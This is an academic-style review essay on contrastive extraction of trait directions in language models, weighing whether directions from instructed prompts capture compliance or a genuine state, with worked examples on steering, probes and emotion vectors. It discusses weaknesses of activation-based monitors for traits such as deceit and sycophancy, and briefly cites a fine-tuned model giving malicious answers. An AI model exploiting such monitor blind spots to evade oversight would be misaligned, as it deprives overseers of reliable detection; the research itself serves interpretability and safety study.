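# Instructed portrayal versus induced state in contrastive concept extraction

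## How a trait direction is extracted, and what an instruction can add to it

Contrastive extraction is a method for locating a concept, such as a trait or an emotion, inside a language model. A researcher runs the model under two conditions that ideally differ only in that concept, records the model's internal activity in both, and subtracts the average activity in one condition from the average in the other. The result is a concept direction, a list of numbers that researchers take to represent the concept. They use these directions to monitor models for traits like sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to strengthen or weaken those traits.

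In the most common version, the two conditions are a prompt instructing the model to display the trait and a prompt instructing it to do the opposite. This takes little effort and works for most traits that have a name. The resulting direction may represent the trait, but it may also represent the instruction and the performance that follows. *Instructed portrayal* is the display of a trait because the prompt asks for it. An *induced state* is a condition of the model that arises without any request for the trait and changes what the model does afterwards. The difference matters most for monitoring, since a detector of deceit has to work when nobody has told the model to deceive.

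### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer and every token position it holds a long list of numbers, its activations at that point. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, describe the standard layout. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part, the MLP, which transforms what has arrived. Neither part overwrites the list. Leaving out a normalising step, each one adds its output to what was already there:

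$$\tilde{x}_\ell = x_\ell + \text{attention}(x_\ell), \qquad x_{\ell+1} = \tilde{x}_\ell + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}_\ell)$$

This running total is called the residual stream, and most researchers take their measurements from it. Because attention can use all the earlier text, the residual stream at the last word of an answer can carry information about an instruction several hundred tokens earlier.

The list has 5,376 entries in Google's Gemma3-27B, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). One can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. The assumption that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. It implies, for example, that the step from "man" to "woman" should be roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context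 Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear precisely why methods built on this assumption work.

A *projection* measures how far an activation lies along a direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, often with nothing more than a projection and a cut-off. Its usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Cosine similarity* compares two directions regardless of their length:

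$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite.

*Steering* tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism direction for the open model Qwen 2.5-7B and had the model play the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $100 to give away. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength of 3.

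### The common pipeline

Most recent trait directions come from one method, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 as "persona vectors". Others have reused it with small changes. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) gives a typical account of the method, covering seven traits and three models.

The researcher first writes opposed system prompts, which are texts placed before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. For sycophancy, one of Wu and Henriksson's prompts includes the instruction "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear", and its counterpart instructs the model to be candid. They use five wordings for each side so that the average does not depend on one phrasing. The researcher then asks the model the same questions under both kinds of prompt and collects the answers. Wu and Henriksson used 20 questions. Sun and Zhang used 50 moral dilemmas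 with five altruistic and five selfish prefixes, which makes 500 combinations per trait.

A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. These scores are used for filtering, but the rules vary. Wu and Henriksson drop answers that score below 50 for either trait manifestation or coherence. Sun and Zhang keep a pair only if the positive answer scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which mapped 240 traits, required each trait to have at least ten prompt pairs whose scores differed by 50 points or more.

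Next comes the averaging. The researcher runs the model over each surviving prompt and answer, records the residual stream at every layer, and takes the mean over the tokens of the answer, which collapses a text of any length into one vector per layer. (Wu and Henriksson also computed a mean over the prompt's tokens and a reading at the prompt's last token, but used the answer mean in their experiments.) The concept direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two groups:

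$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^+} \bar h_\ell(x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D^-} \bar h_\ell(x,y)$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the sets of prompts $x$ and answers $y$ that passed the filter, and $\bar h_\ell$ is the mean activation over the answer's tokens. Last, the researcher picks a layer to work with. Wu and Henriksson settled on one about halfway up each model, and Sun and Zhang on layer 20 of 28.

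Two details of this recipe affect what the direction can mean. One is where the labels come from. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) write that examples "inherit their positive or negative label from the prompt set". An answer is labeled an example of evil because the prompt asked for evil. The judge then removes answers that do not follow the prompt, whether it asked for the trait or its opposite. In the remaining answers, the model almost always shows what the prompt requested, so analyzing those answers alone cannot establish whether the direction reflects the request or the trait shown.

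The instruction is also still in the text when the researcher records the activations. Perin and colleagues run the model on the prompt and answer joined together. Averaging over the answer's tokens leaves out the activations at the instruction's positions, but attention carries information from those positions into every token of the answer.

The recipe depends on the model following the instruction to show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the positive set was empty and there was nothing to subtract from. Yet the original model did produce the trait when Zeng and colleagues added an evil direction taken from a fine-tuned variant of it. The original model therefore had a usable direction,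 but the recipe could not extract it because the model refused the request.

### Other sources of contrast

Instructions are only one way to make two conditions differ. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of set-up in *Representation Engineering*, an early and influential statement of the approach. For concepts such as utility or morality, they showed the model texts that varied in the concept and asked how much of it each text contained. For what they called functions, such as honesty, they compared an experimental prompt, which required the model to carry out the function, with a reference prompt that did not. Prompts such as "pretend you are an honest person" belong with the functions. They ask for a role, whereas later system prompts ask for a manner of answering, but in both cases the label comes from the request.

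Paired answers make it unnecessary to ask the model for a behaviour. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions with one answer that shows a behaviour and one that shows its opposite. It appends either "A" or "B" to the same question and reads the activations at that letter. The two texts differ in a single token, and averaging over hundreds of questions should cancel anything specific to one question. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) does something similar with whole sentences, using 200 pairs per personality trait that match in length, topic and syntax. The drawback is that the model only reads the behaviour, in text that someone else wrote.

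When a direction is extracted from stories, the trait belongs to a third party. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) averaged activations over stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) applied the same idea to a small Llama model and did not allow the stories to name the emotion.

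Finally, the contrast can come from something that happens to the model during a task. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of a guessing game. The assistant in the game rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and gets only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once it has found the criterion, its next paragraph contains a point at which the criterion is met, and the direction is the mean activation after that point minus the mean before it. No prompt mentions confidence or success as a trait to display. On criteria not used to construct it, the direction separated "after" tokens from "before" tokens with an AUROC above 0.95. That figure somewhat overstates the direction's performance, because "after" tokens also always come later in the paragraph. In a harder test, on competition mathematics problems with no such layout, the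 same direction separated questions on which the model later expressed confidence in its answer from the others with an AUROC above 0.75.

Using an emotional stimulus instead of an instruction does not guarantee that the extracted direction excludes portrayal, because filtering for visible emotion can reintroduce it. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) contrasts an emotional image with a neutral one under the same neutral text, so only the image differs. But it then keeps only the pairs in which the model visibly exhibited the target emotion, which excludes cases where the image changed something inside the model that did not show in its answer.

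### What counts as a state

We can only ask whether a direction captures a state if we define "state" without depending on whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a human under an emotion and are produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They add that this does not imply subjective experience. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going*, likewise restrict the word "functional" to behaviour. They require an axis for any condition to track it, so that projections rise and fall with the condition, and to modulate it, so that steering along the axis changes what the model does.

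*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* adds the requirement that a state affect a broad range of behaviour. Suppose training stops a model from voicing frustration but leaves its confidence, refusals and written reasoning unchanged. The natural conclusion is that the training changed the expression and not the state. The essay raises the same doubt about system prompts, which may change little beyond what a model expresses. Together, these requirements define a state as a condition of the model that shifts several later behaviours coherently, including behaviours that no prompt asked for. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It argues that an emotion in a biological system also reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, and that the representations in Anthropic's model Claude modulate output without doing so. The weaker definition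 is enough for judging an extraction method, because it already excludes a performance that changes only the requested words.

### Four things in one difference

A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two conditions, including differences the researcher did not intend. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as things that commonly differ along with the concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a deliberate confound. They built directions for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. These directions had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic, and their steering score was 46% lower than that of directions built from balanced data. Their remedy, which removes the variation that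 a concept shares with the other concepts in the dataset, recovered most of the loss. It is less clear that this would help with instructions, because a request for cruelty occurs only in the cruelty examples and so looks like part of the concept.

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that a contaminated direction can look convincing. A small Llama model answered "entailment" to every logic question, including those where the right answer was "contradiction". They subtracted the model's activations on failures from those on successes and steered with the result. This raised accuracy to 100% when applied only to the questions the model had been getting wrong, but cut it from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions the model had already mastered. Success on the hard questions had always coincided with the word "contradiction",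 and the direction was pushing the model towards that word.

With opposed system prompts, at least four things can go together in this way: the generic fact of being under an instruction ($g$), the content of that instruction ($c$), the words the model produces ($w$) and the state ($s$). As a simplification, suppose that they add up on top of a common baseline. An instruction to show the trait (+) minus an instruction to show its opposite (−) then gives

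$$v_{\text{opposed}} = (c^+ - c^-) + (w^+ - w^-) + (s^+ - s^-)$$

The generic part $g$ is present on both sides and cancels. The content does not, because "be cruel" and "be kind" are different contents, and the subtraction keeps exactly what is different about them. If the comparison is between an instruction and no instruction at all (0), neither part cancels:

$$v_{\text{uninstructed baseline}} = g + c^+ + (w^+ - w^0) + (s^+ - s^0)$$

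Even with opposed prompts, $g$ cancels completely only if both instructions engage the model equally. That is doubtful for a trait like evil, where one prompt goes against the model's training and the other matches what the model would have done anyway.

There is little evidence for a generic component. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) built a direction to shift whether a model favors system or user instructions, and found that it affected instruction following regardless of who gave the instruction, as a general "follow the instruction" component would. But random directions had a similar kind of effect.

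There is better reason to think that the instruction's content gets into the direction. Wang and colleagues gave a model the same neutral events under instructions to express one of six emotions, read the activations at the last input token, and subtracted the mean over all six. Every condition includes an instruction, so subtracting the mean removes what the instructions share. A probe could then tell the emotions apart perfectly at layer 0, the first layer, although the token it was reading was identical in all six conditions. At that depth the model has had only one round of attention to bring in information from the prompt, so the probe was probably detecting little more than the emotion word itself. Deeper layers show clusters that are more plausibly about emotion in general (anger near disgust, sadness near fear), and directions from the middle layers produced the right emotion 91%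 of the time after the researchers removed the instruction. This shows that the directions can cause the model to express an emotion, but they may still contain the instruction's content.

The wording of a response also affects its activations. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations in their multiple-choice data always separate by whether the last token was "A" or "B", but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the model. They could control for the letter because either letter can be assigned to either behaviour. This control isn't possible with free text, because cruel answers contain cruel words.

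Sun and Zhang's results show what can happen when a direction captures much of its trait through wording. They steered a model with a forgiveness direction they had built, in a game where the other player had earlier betrayed the model's trust. With stronger steering, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. It wrote at length about rebuilding confidence while sending small, cautious sums. The direction therefore does poorly under the functional definition of a state, which requires behaviours to change together.

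### A toy example

Three dimensions are enough to see why the usual measurements struggle with this. Let one axis stand for the state, one for the content of an instruction and one for the content of an event, such as a failed task or an insult. The axes are orthogonal and each has length 1. Words and the generic component are left aside. Extraction from instructions finds the state together with the instruction's content, so its direction is (1, 1, 0). Extraction from events finds the state together with the event's content, which gives (1, 0, 1). Their cosine is

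$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

Each direction can now serve as a probe. Scaled to length 1, the instructed direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the event-induced direction is (0.71, 0, 0.71).

| What the model is doing | Activation | Score, instructed direction | Score, event-induced direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the state, no instruction | (1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
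| Performing on request, no state | (0, 1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 |
| Processing the event, no state | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Performing and in the state | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The instructed direction gives a pure performance and a pure state the same score. As a detector, it would separate either one from neutral text with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for separating the state from the performance would be 0.5. A researcher who tested it only against neutral text would miss this failure. Steering with (1, 1, 0) pushes along both the state and performance axes, so a change in behaviour could come from either. The event-induced direction doesn't respond to the performance, but it gives a false positive when the model processes the event without being in the state.

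The cosine between the two directions is limited evidence of whether both contain the state. Even if the instructed direction contained no instruction content, the cosine would be only 0.71, because the event-induced direction also contains something other than the state. If the instruction's content had twice the weight of the state, the cosine would drop to 0.32, even though the state was fully present in both directions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the directions for single-word concepts have an average pairwise cosine of 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. A cosine of 0.5 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which is high but possible for two unrelated concepts.

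Overlap can come from something other than the state, such as vocabulary. If the shared axis represents bitter words that appear in both the instructed and the event-induced answers, the cosine is still 0.5 even when no state is present in either. Interpreting a cosine between, say, instructed and uninstructed deception therefore requires other evidence, most importantly whether the shared part changes behaviour that neither the instruction nor the event called for.

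## The case that instructed prompts capture compliance

A sceptic could argue that a direction extracted from prompts that instruct a model to be cruel mainly represents "I have been told to be cruel". If so, it would activate whenever a model carries out such a request, and might not activate when a model turns cruel unprompted. No group of researchers has declared this position, which combines arguments that several authors made for other purposes. Some of these authors use instructed directions themselves.

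Opposed prompts both give the model an instruction, so subtracting their activations removes the general effect of being instructed. The view that instructed prompts capture compliance therefore has to rest on the content of the instructions, which differs between the prompts and survives the subtraction.

### What the data cannot separate

Suppose that a model's average activation is a baseline $h_0$, plus $a$ if the prompt asks for cruelty, plus $b$ if the model is in a cruel state:

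$$h = h_0 + i\,a + t\,b, \qquad i, t \in \{0, 1\}$$

On the compliance view, the standard recipe supplies examples in which $i$ and $t$ are both 1 and examples in which both are 0. The difference between them is $a + b$. This result fits a model that only performs ($b = 0$) as well as one in which the instruction has no effect of its own ($a = 0$). Adding questions or wordings doesn't help, since each adds another example of the same two combinations. Separating $a$ from $b$ requires cases where $i$ and $t$ differ, such as cruelty that nobody requested. The recipe has no such condition, and its filter discards the answers in which the model ignored the request. Even those answers would be imperfect evidence, because the judge rates text, and a model can also produce cruel text when it is only performing.

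Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if two concepts, for example sentiment and topic, always change together in the data, no method can recover either one separately. Computing the direction differently does not solve this problem. Yuan and Vlachos, whose steering vector turned out to push towards the word "contradiction", replaced the difference of means with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Accuracy on the questions the model had already mastered still fell to 44.2%. They suggest, among other remedies, balancing successes and failures within each answer class, but a researcher cannot balance instruction against trait when half the combinations are missing from the data.

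Robustness checks can miss the problem for the same reason. *PERSONA* (2026) varied which language model wrote the opposed prompts and found that the directions steered well even with a small open model's prompts, but every version of the prompts still asked for the trait.

This argument shows that the standard data cannot rule out a large $a$, but it gives no reason to think that $a$ is larger than $b$, which must be true for "mainly" to be accurate.

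### Distance from the default assistant

*The Assistant Axis* suggests what part of $a$ might be. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and leviathan, and asked three open models the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 from the default assistant, using either neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no prompt. A judge sorted the role answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. The researchers then averaged the activations within each of the first two groups to get the role vectors.

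PCA on these vectors produced a first component with bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The order of roles along it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The default assistant was close to one end, only 0.03 away on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles. On the other leading components, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean activation of the fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

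Repeating the analysis with 240 traits again produced a leading component of this kind, with traits expected of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

A trait direction could include a dimension for distance from the model's default character because "be cruel" takes a model far from that default, while "be kind" hardly moves it. If the cruel answers lie 5 units from the default along this dimension and the kind ones lie 1 unit from it, subtraction leaves 4 units of distance, on top of anything specific to cruelty. The distance cancels only if both prompts move the model equally far. A cruelty monitor that contained much of it would also respond to a model playing a harmless pirate.

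Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, measured this part for one instructed trait, a "compliant" persona. The cosine between its direction and the Assistant Axis was 0.10 in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Squaring these values shows that the axis accounted for only 1% to 2% of the direction's squared length. That is good evidence against heavy contamination in this case, but I would not expect the same result for every trait, because an evil or bitter assistant, unlike a compliant one, is no longer recognisably an assistant.

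Models can also move away from their default character without being told to act. *The Assistant Axis* reports long conversations in which the models had no system prompt or assigned role. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it when a simulated user described emotional troubles or pressed them about AI self-awareness. Position on the axis therefore seems to depend on which character the model is presenting, whether that character came from an instruction or from the conversation.

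A sceptic can still argue that the character is a performance and the assistant remains intact underneath. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this some support. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, to compare the assistant with four role-played personas. A feature that introduces the model's identity as an artificial system fired in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the persona. But of the four personas, a robot expressed the core assistant features most strongly, so some of this activity may belong to the character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether a model playing a character also represents that character's claims as true.

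### One trait under several personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that trait vectors changed when the researchers re-extracted them under different prompted personas. Assertiveness, for example, had a different representation in each persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they accompanied differences in probe performance and steering effects. If the vectors represented the traits themselves, they should have stayed much the same whichever character the model was playing.

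This result is a problem for both the trait reading and the simplest compliance reading. An instruction to be assertive has the same content whoever receives it, so a vector made of instruction content should also have stayed the same. The finding fits better with a vector that represents how a particular character would carry out the instruction. *Personascope*, a project to measure how deeply models adopt personas, notes that the active persona can shape how a model interprets instructions, which would produce this pattern.

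Context can also change a vector even when the persona stays the same. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) used the standard recipe to build directions for the assistant character in many languages. Their cosine similarity to the English direction was 0.918 for the highest-resource languages and 0.713 for the lowest-resource ones. Some of the variation between personas may likewise be ordinary sensitivity to context.

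*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* offers a counterexample to strong persona-dependence. It trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and found a preference vector that tracked the model's preferences as prompts and situations changed them. The vector may have carried over because the labels came from choices instead of requests to display a preference. But preference and assertiveness are different enough that the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

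### "I am cruel" and "you are cruel"

*The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models* compared a model showing a trait with a user showing it. The researchers first extracted a model vector in the usual way, from opposed system prompts. They then gave the model its own answers as messages from a user, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and extracted a user vector. They call the difference between the two an "I-and-Thou" vector. The two vectors were often nearly orthogonal. Both were stable when the researchers split the data in half, so noise does not explain the result.

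The researchers interpret the difference between the model and user vectors as evidence that models represent themselves and others separately. The result is also consistent with the compliance view, because the trait instruction was present only for the model vector. The speaker and the instruction changed together, so either could have caused the difference. The researchers list "prompt leakage" from the instructions as a confound they cannot fully rule out.

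Using identical text in both conditions controls content less well than they assume. They read activations at the end of the prompt, at the start of the response, or averaged over the response. In the model condition the cruel text is the response, while in the user condition it is part of the prompt and the response is the model's reply to it. Averaging over the response therefore compares cruel text with a reply to cruel text.

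Sun and Zhang provide a useful comparison because they used instructions for both sides. They built one altruism vector for the model's own behaviour and another for its expectation that others would be altruistic. Steering with the expectation vector changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering with the altruism vector did. The two vectors were partially distinct but not fully orthogonal. A self-other difference can therefore plausibly explain some of the separation, but measuring how much is left would require an experiment that varies speaker and instruction independently.

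### Many vectors, one behaviour

The usual defence of a trait direction is that steering with it produces the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this cannot show the direction to be the right one. For small changes, steering at one layer shifts the model's output scores approximately linearly:

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o_0(x) + \alpha J(x)\,v$$

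Here $x$ is the prompt, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives how much each output score changes with each entry of the activation. Suppose some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so $Jv_0 = 0$. Then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. Adding different multiples of $v_0$ gives infinitely many such vectors.

The theorem assumes that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough for different personas to produce distinguishable activations, and that $J$ has rank of at least 1, so steering has some effect. These assumptions don't guarantee that $v_0$ exists. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces, $J$ has far more rows than columns, so it could have no null space (the set of directions with zero effect). Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the *effective*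 rank of $J$ is low, which makes the equivalence approximate. The same $v_0$ would also have to leave the output unchanged for every prompt, even though $J$ changes from prompt to prompt.

Their main experiment used five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They added random unit vectors orthogonal to $v$ and had classifiers score the steered outputs on 100 prompts. The average difference, in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. But if $v$ is much longer than 1, adding a unit vector barely changes it, so we should expect similar behaviour. In a further test across different kinds of prompt, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attributed to noisy classifiers.

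In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added vector as long as the steering vector and compared the output scores directly. If the added vector lay in the null space, the scores would not move. In Qwen they moved 85% to 105% as much as under the original steering, and in Llama 54% to 84%. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this shift was smaller than the one from swapping $v$ for a random vector of the same length. That is expected from geometry alone, because the swap is a step about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If a model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the first shift to the second would be 0.71, and the Qwen ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73.

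The experiments thus show that different vectors can get similar classifier scores, but not that the model treats the vectors alike. The weaker finding is enough for this dispute, because if a trait vector and the same vector with instruction content added both produce polite text, we cannot distinguish them by a politeness score. This removes one piece of evidence for the trait reading but does not support the compliance reading. Extraction is still not arbitrary, because the difference of means is unique and can be computed from the activations.

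### The reply from steering

Defenders of instructed directions first argue that generic compliance cancels out, and Sun and Zhang's data support them. Responses under selfish instructions and under no instruction projected largely similarly onto the altruism direction, whereas a direction for "I am following an instruction" should have separated them. The altruism direction could still represent "I have been told to be generous", since neither condition included that instruction.

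They also argue that the directions work when no instruction is present, as when steering made Sun and Zhang's model more generous in the Dictator Game. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, removed the instruction from the extraction too. They used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Instead of a system prompt, they gave the model a description of a third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and had it continue a text about what Alex would do. Directions extracted within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining still steered the finished chat model. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, early directions for evil had almost no effect on the chat version.

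Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil directions from dialogue and from narration, and used each kind of direction to steer each kind of text. Unsteered text scored below 2 out of 100 for evil. All nine combinations raised the score, by 3.7 to 25.5 points, and eight of the increases were statistically significant. The direction from narration raised the score for dialogue more (25.5 points) than the direction from dialogue did (18.8 points).

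This is the best evidence against the literal version of the compliance view. A base model given a description of Alex has no instruction to follow, so the direction cannot represent obedience. It could still represent portrayal, because the description specifies the trait and the model writes a character who fits it.

*Where is the Mind?* reviews work in which directions extracted from instructions to exhibit or suppress a trait predicted and controlled the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Nobody requests or describes the trait during that fine-tuning, so if the directions represented only the instruction, it is not obvious why they would predict or control these changes.

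*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a model that gave malicious answers to general questions after researchers fine-tuned it only to delete files by force.

Steering without a prompt is limited evidence against the compliance view, because a vector that represents an instruction can also change behaviour when no instruction is present. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computed vectors for explicit instructions and added them to models whose input contained no instruction. Compliance rose from about 10% to about 30%. The compliance view predicts the same kind of effect for trait vectors.

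Steering can also produce an effect through a pathway the model does not normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses earlier work in which an intervention activated a dormant pathway. It also reports a case where changing a single direction reduced the measured output difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% reduction from replacing the whole activation that contained it. Conversely, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary probes rely partly on directions with little causal influence. Removing those directions greatly improved steering and left detection largely intact.

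Successful steering shows that adding the vector is sufficient to change the measured behaviour under the conditions tested, which Joshi and colleagues call a control handle. It does not show that the vector contains only one concept, that no other vector would work, or that the model uses this direction when it shows the trait unprompted. Joshi and colleagues suggest looking for transfer to new settings and for effects specific to the concept. A simple first step is to measure the model's choices as well as its words. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, where the model decides how much to repay a player it has harmed, the strongest altruism steering tripled the judge's ratings but raised the repayment by only half.

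## The case that portrayal and state share one representation

If a language model produces text only by working out what some character would write, its ordinary helpful answers are as much a portrayal as the cruel answers it gives on request. This would contradict the compliance view's assumption that the model has a state of its own, which a performance could leave unchanged. Both kinds of answer would draw on the same internal representations of traits and emotions. An instruction to be cruel would select a different character without using a separate mechanism for performing, so a direction extracted from that instruction could be a good way to find cruelty wherever it occurs.

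### A model that always plays a character

In 2023 Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed role-play as a way to understand chatbots. In Sofroniew and colleagues' summary, the model is a simulator that maintains a distribution over possible characters. On this view, an instruction to be cruel and a conversation that gradually turns hostile both shift the same distribution.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because the text it has to predict comes from many people, real and fictional. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a chatbot, then elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Chatbot users are therefore interacting with "something roughly like a character in an LLM-generated story".

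Sofroniew and colleagues explain why such a character would come with emotions. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents anger can better predict what a customer will write. Developers later train the Assistant to be helpful and honest, but they can't specify its behaviour in every situation, and the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. They compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the acting.

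The weaker claim this argument supports is that portrayals and the Assistant's own reactions use the same general machinery for modelling characters. The stronger claim is that a single direction represents a concept such as anger, whether in a fictional villain, an instructed role or the Assistant. A detector built from instructed prompts relies on something close to the stronger claim, but the finding that trait vectors change with the persona counts against the simplest version of that claim. Under either claim, a character that only speaks the requested words still differs from one whose trait also changes its later choices.

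Marks and colleagues' account may also not hold for future models. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how persona-like models will remain as reinforcement learning, which trains them on task outcomes, scales up.

If the stronger claim is true, a vector extracted from stories about fictional people should be active when the Assistant faces a similar situation, and adding it to the model's activations should change what the Assistant does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

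### Extracting emotion vectors from stories

Claude wrote one-paragraph stories for 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate", on 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each topic, or 205,200 in total. The prompt prohibited the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts.

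The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, where the emotion should be apparent. Let $\bar h_e$ be the average over all stories for emotion $e$. Subtracting the mean over all emotions removes what the stories have in common:

$$u_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral dialogues, took enough of the leading components, $p_1, \dots, p_K$, to explain half of the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector:

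$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

The main findings also held without this step. Most of the analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Unlike opposed system prompts, this method puts no request to show an emotion before the text when the activations are recorded, so the content of an instruction could not enter the vectors in the usual way. As with opposed prompts, the wording of the text still could, because stories about fear often mention shaking hands and shallow breathing. The plots seem to have had little effect, however. When the researchers steered Claude with the vectors and asked "What just happened?", it replied that the conversation had only just begun and did not invent events from the stories.

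### Emotions that the prompt does not name

The first tests used 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, a user reports a daughter's first steps, and in another, a user has been unemployed for 18 months and faces eviction. The researchers read the activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the answer. The vector for the intended emotion generally matched these activations best ("happy" for the first steps, "desperate" for the eviction). The "loving" vector was active in all 12, which fits an Assistant that is about to reply with sympathy.

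A happy message usually gets a happy answer, so these results do not show whether the vectors were responding to the user's emotion or the Assistant's. The researchers therefore wrote eight messages where the Assistant should respond with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user cheerfully announces a plan to drive through the night without sleep. Vector activations at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with those at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.11). Activations at the colon predicted the emotional content of the answer better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

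Another test changed only a number. As the Tylenol dose a user reported taking for back pain increased, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a variant, the user felt great and asked for more Tylenol after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose in the later layers, even though the user expressed no fear in either version. Almost every word is the same in the two versions, so the vector must be responding to the meaning of the dose.

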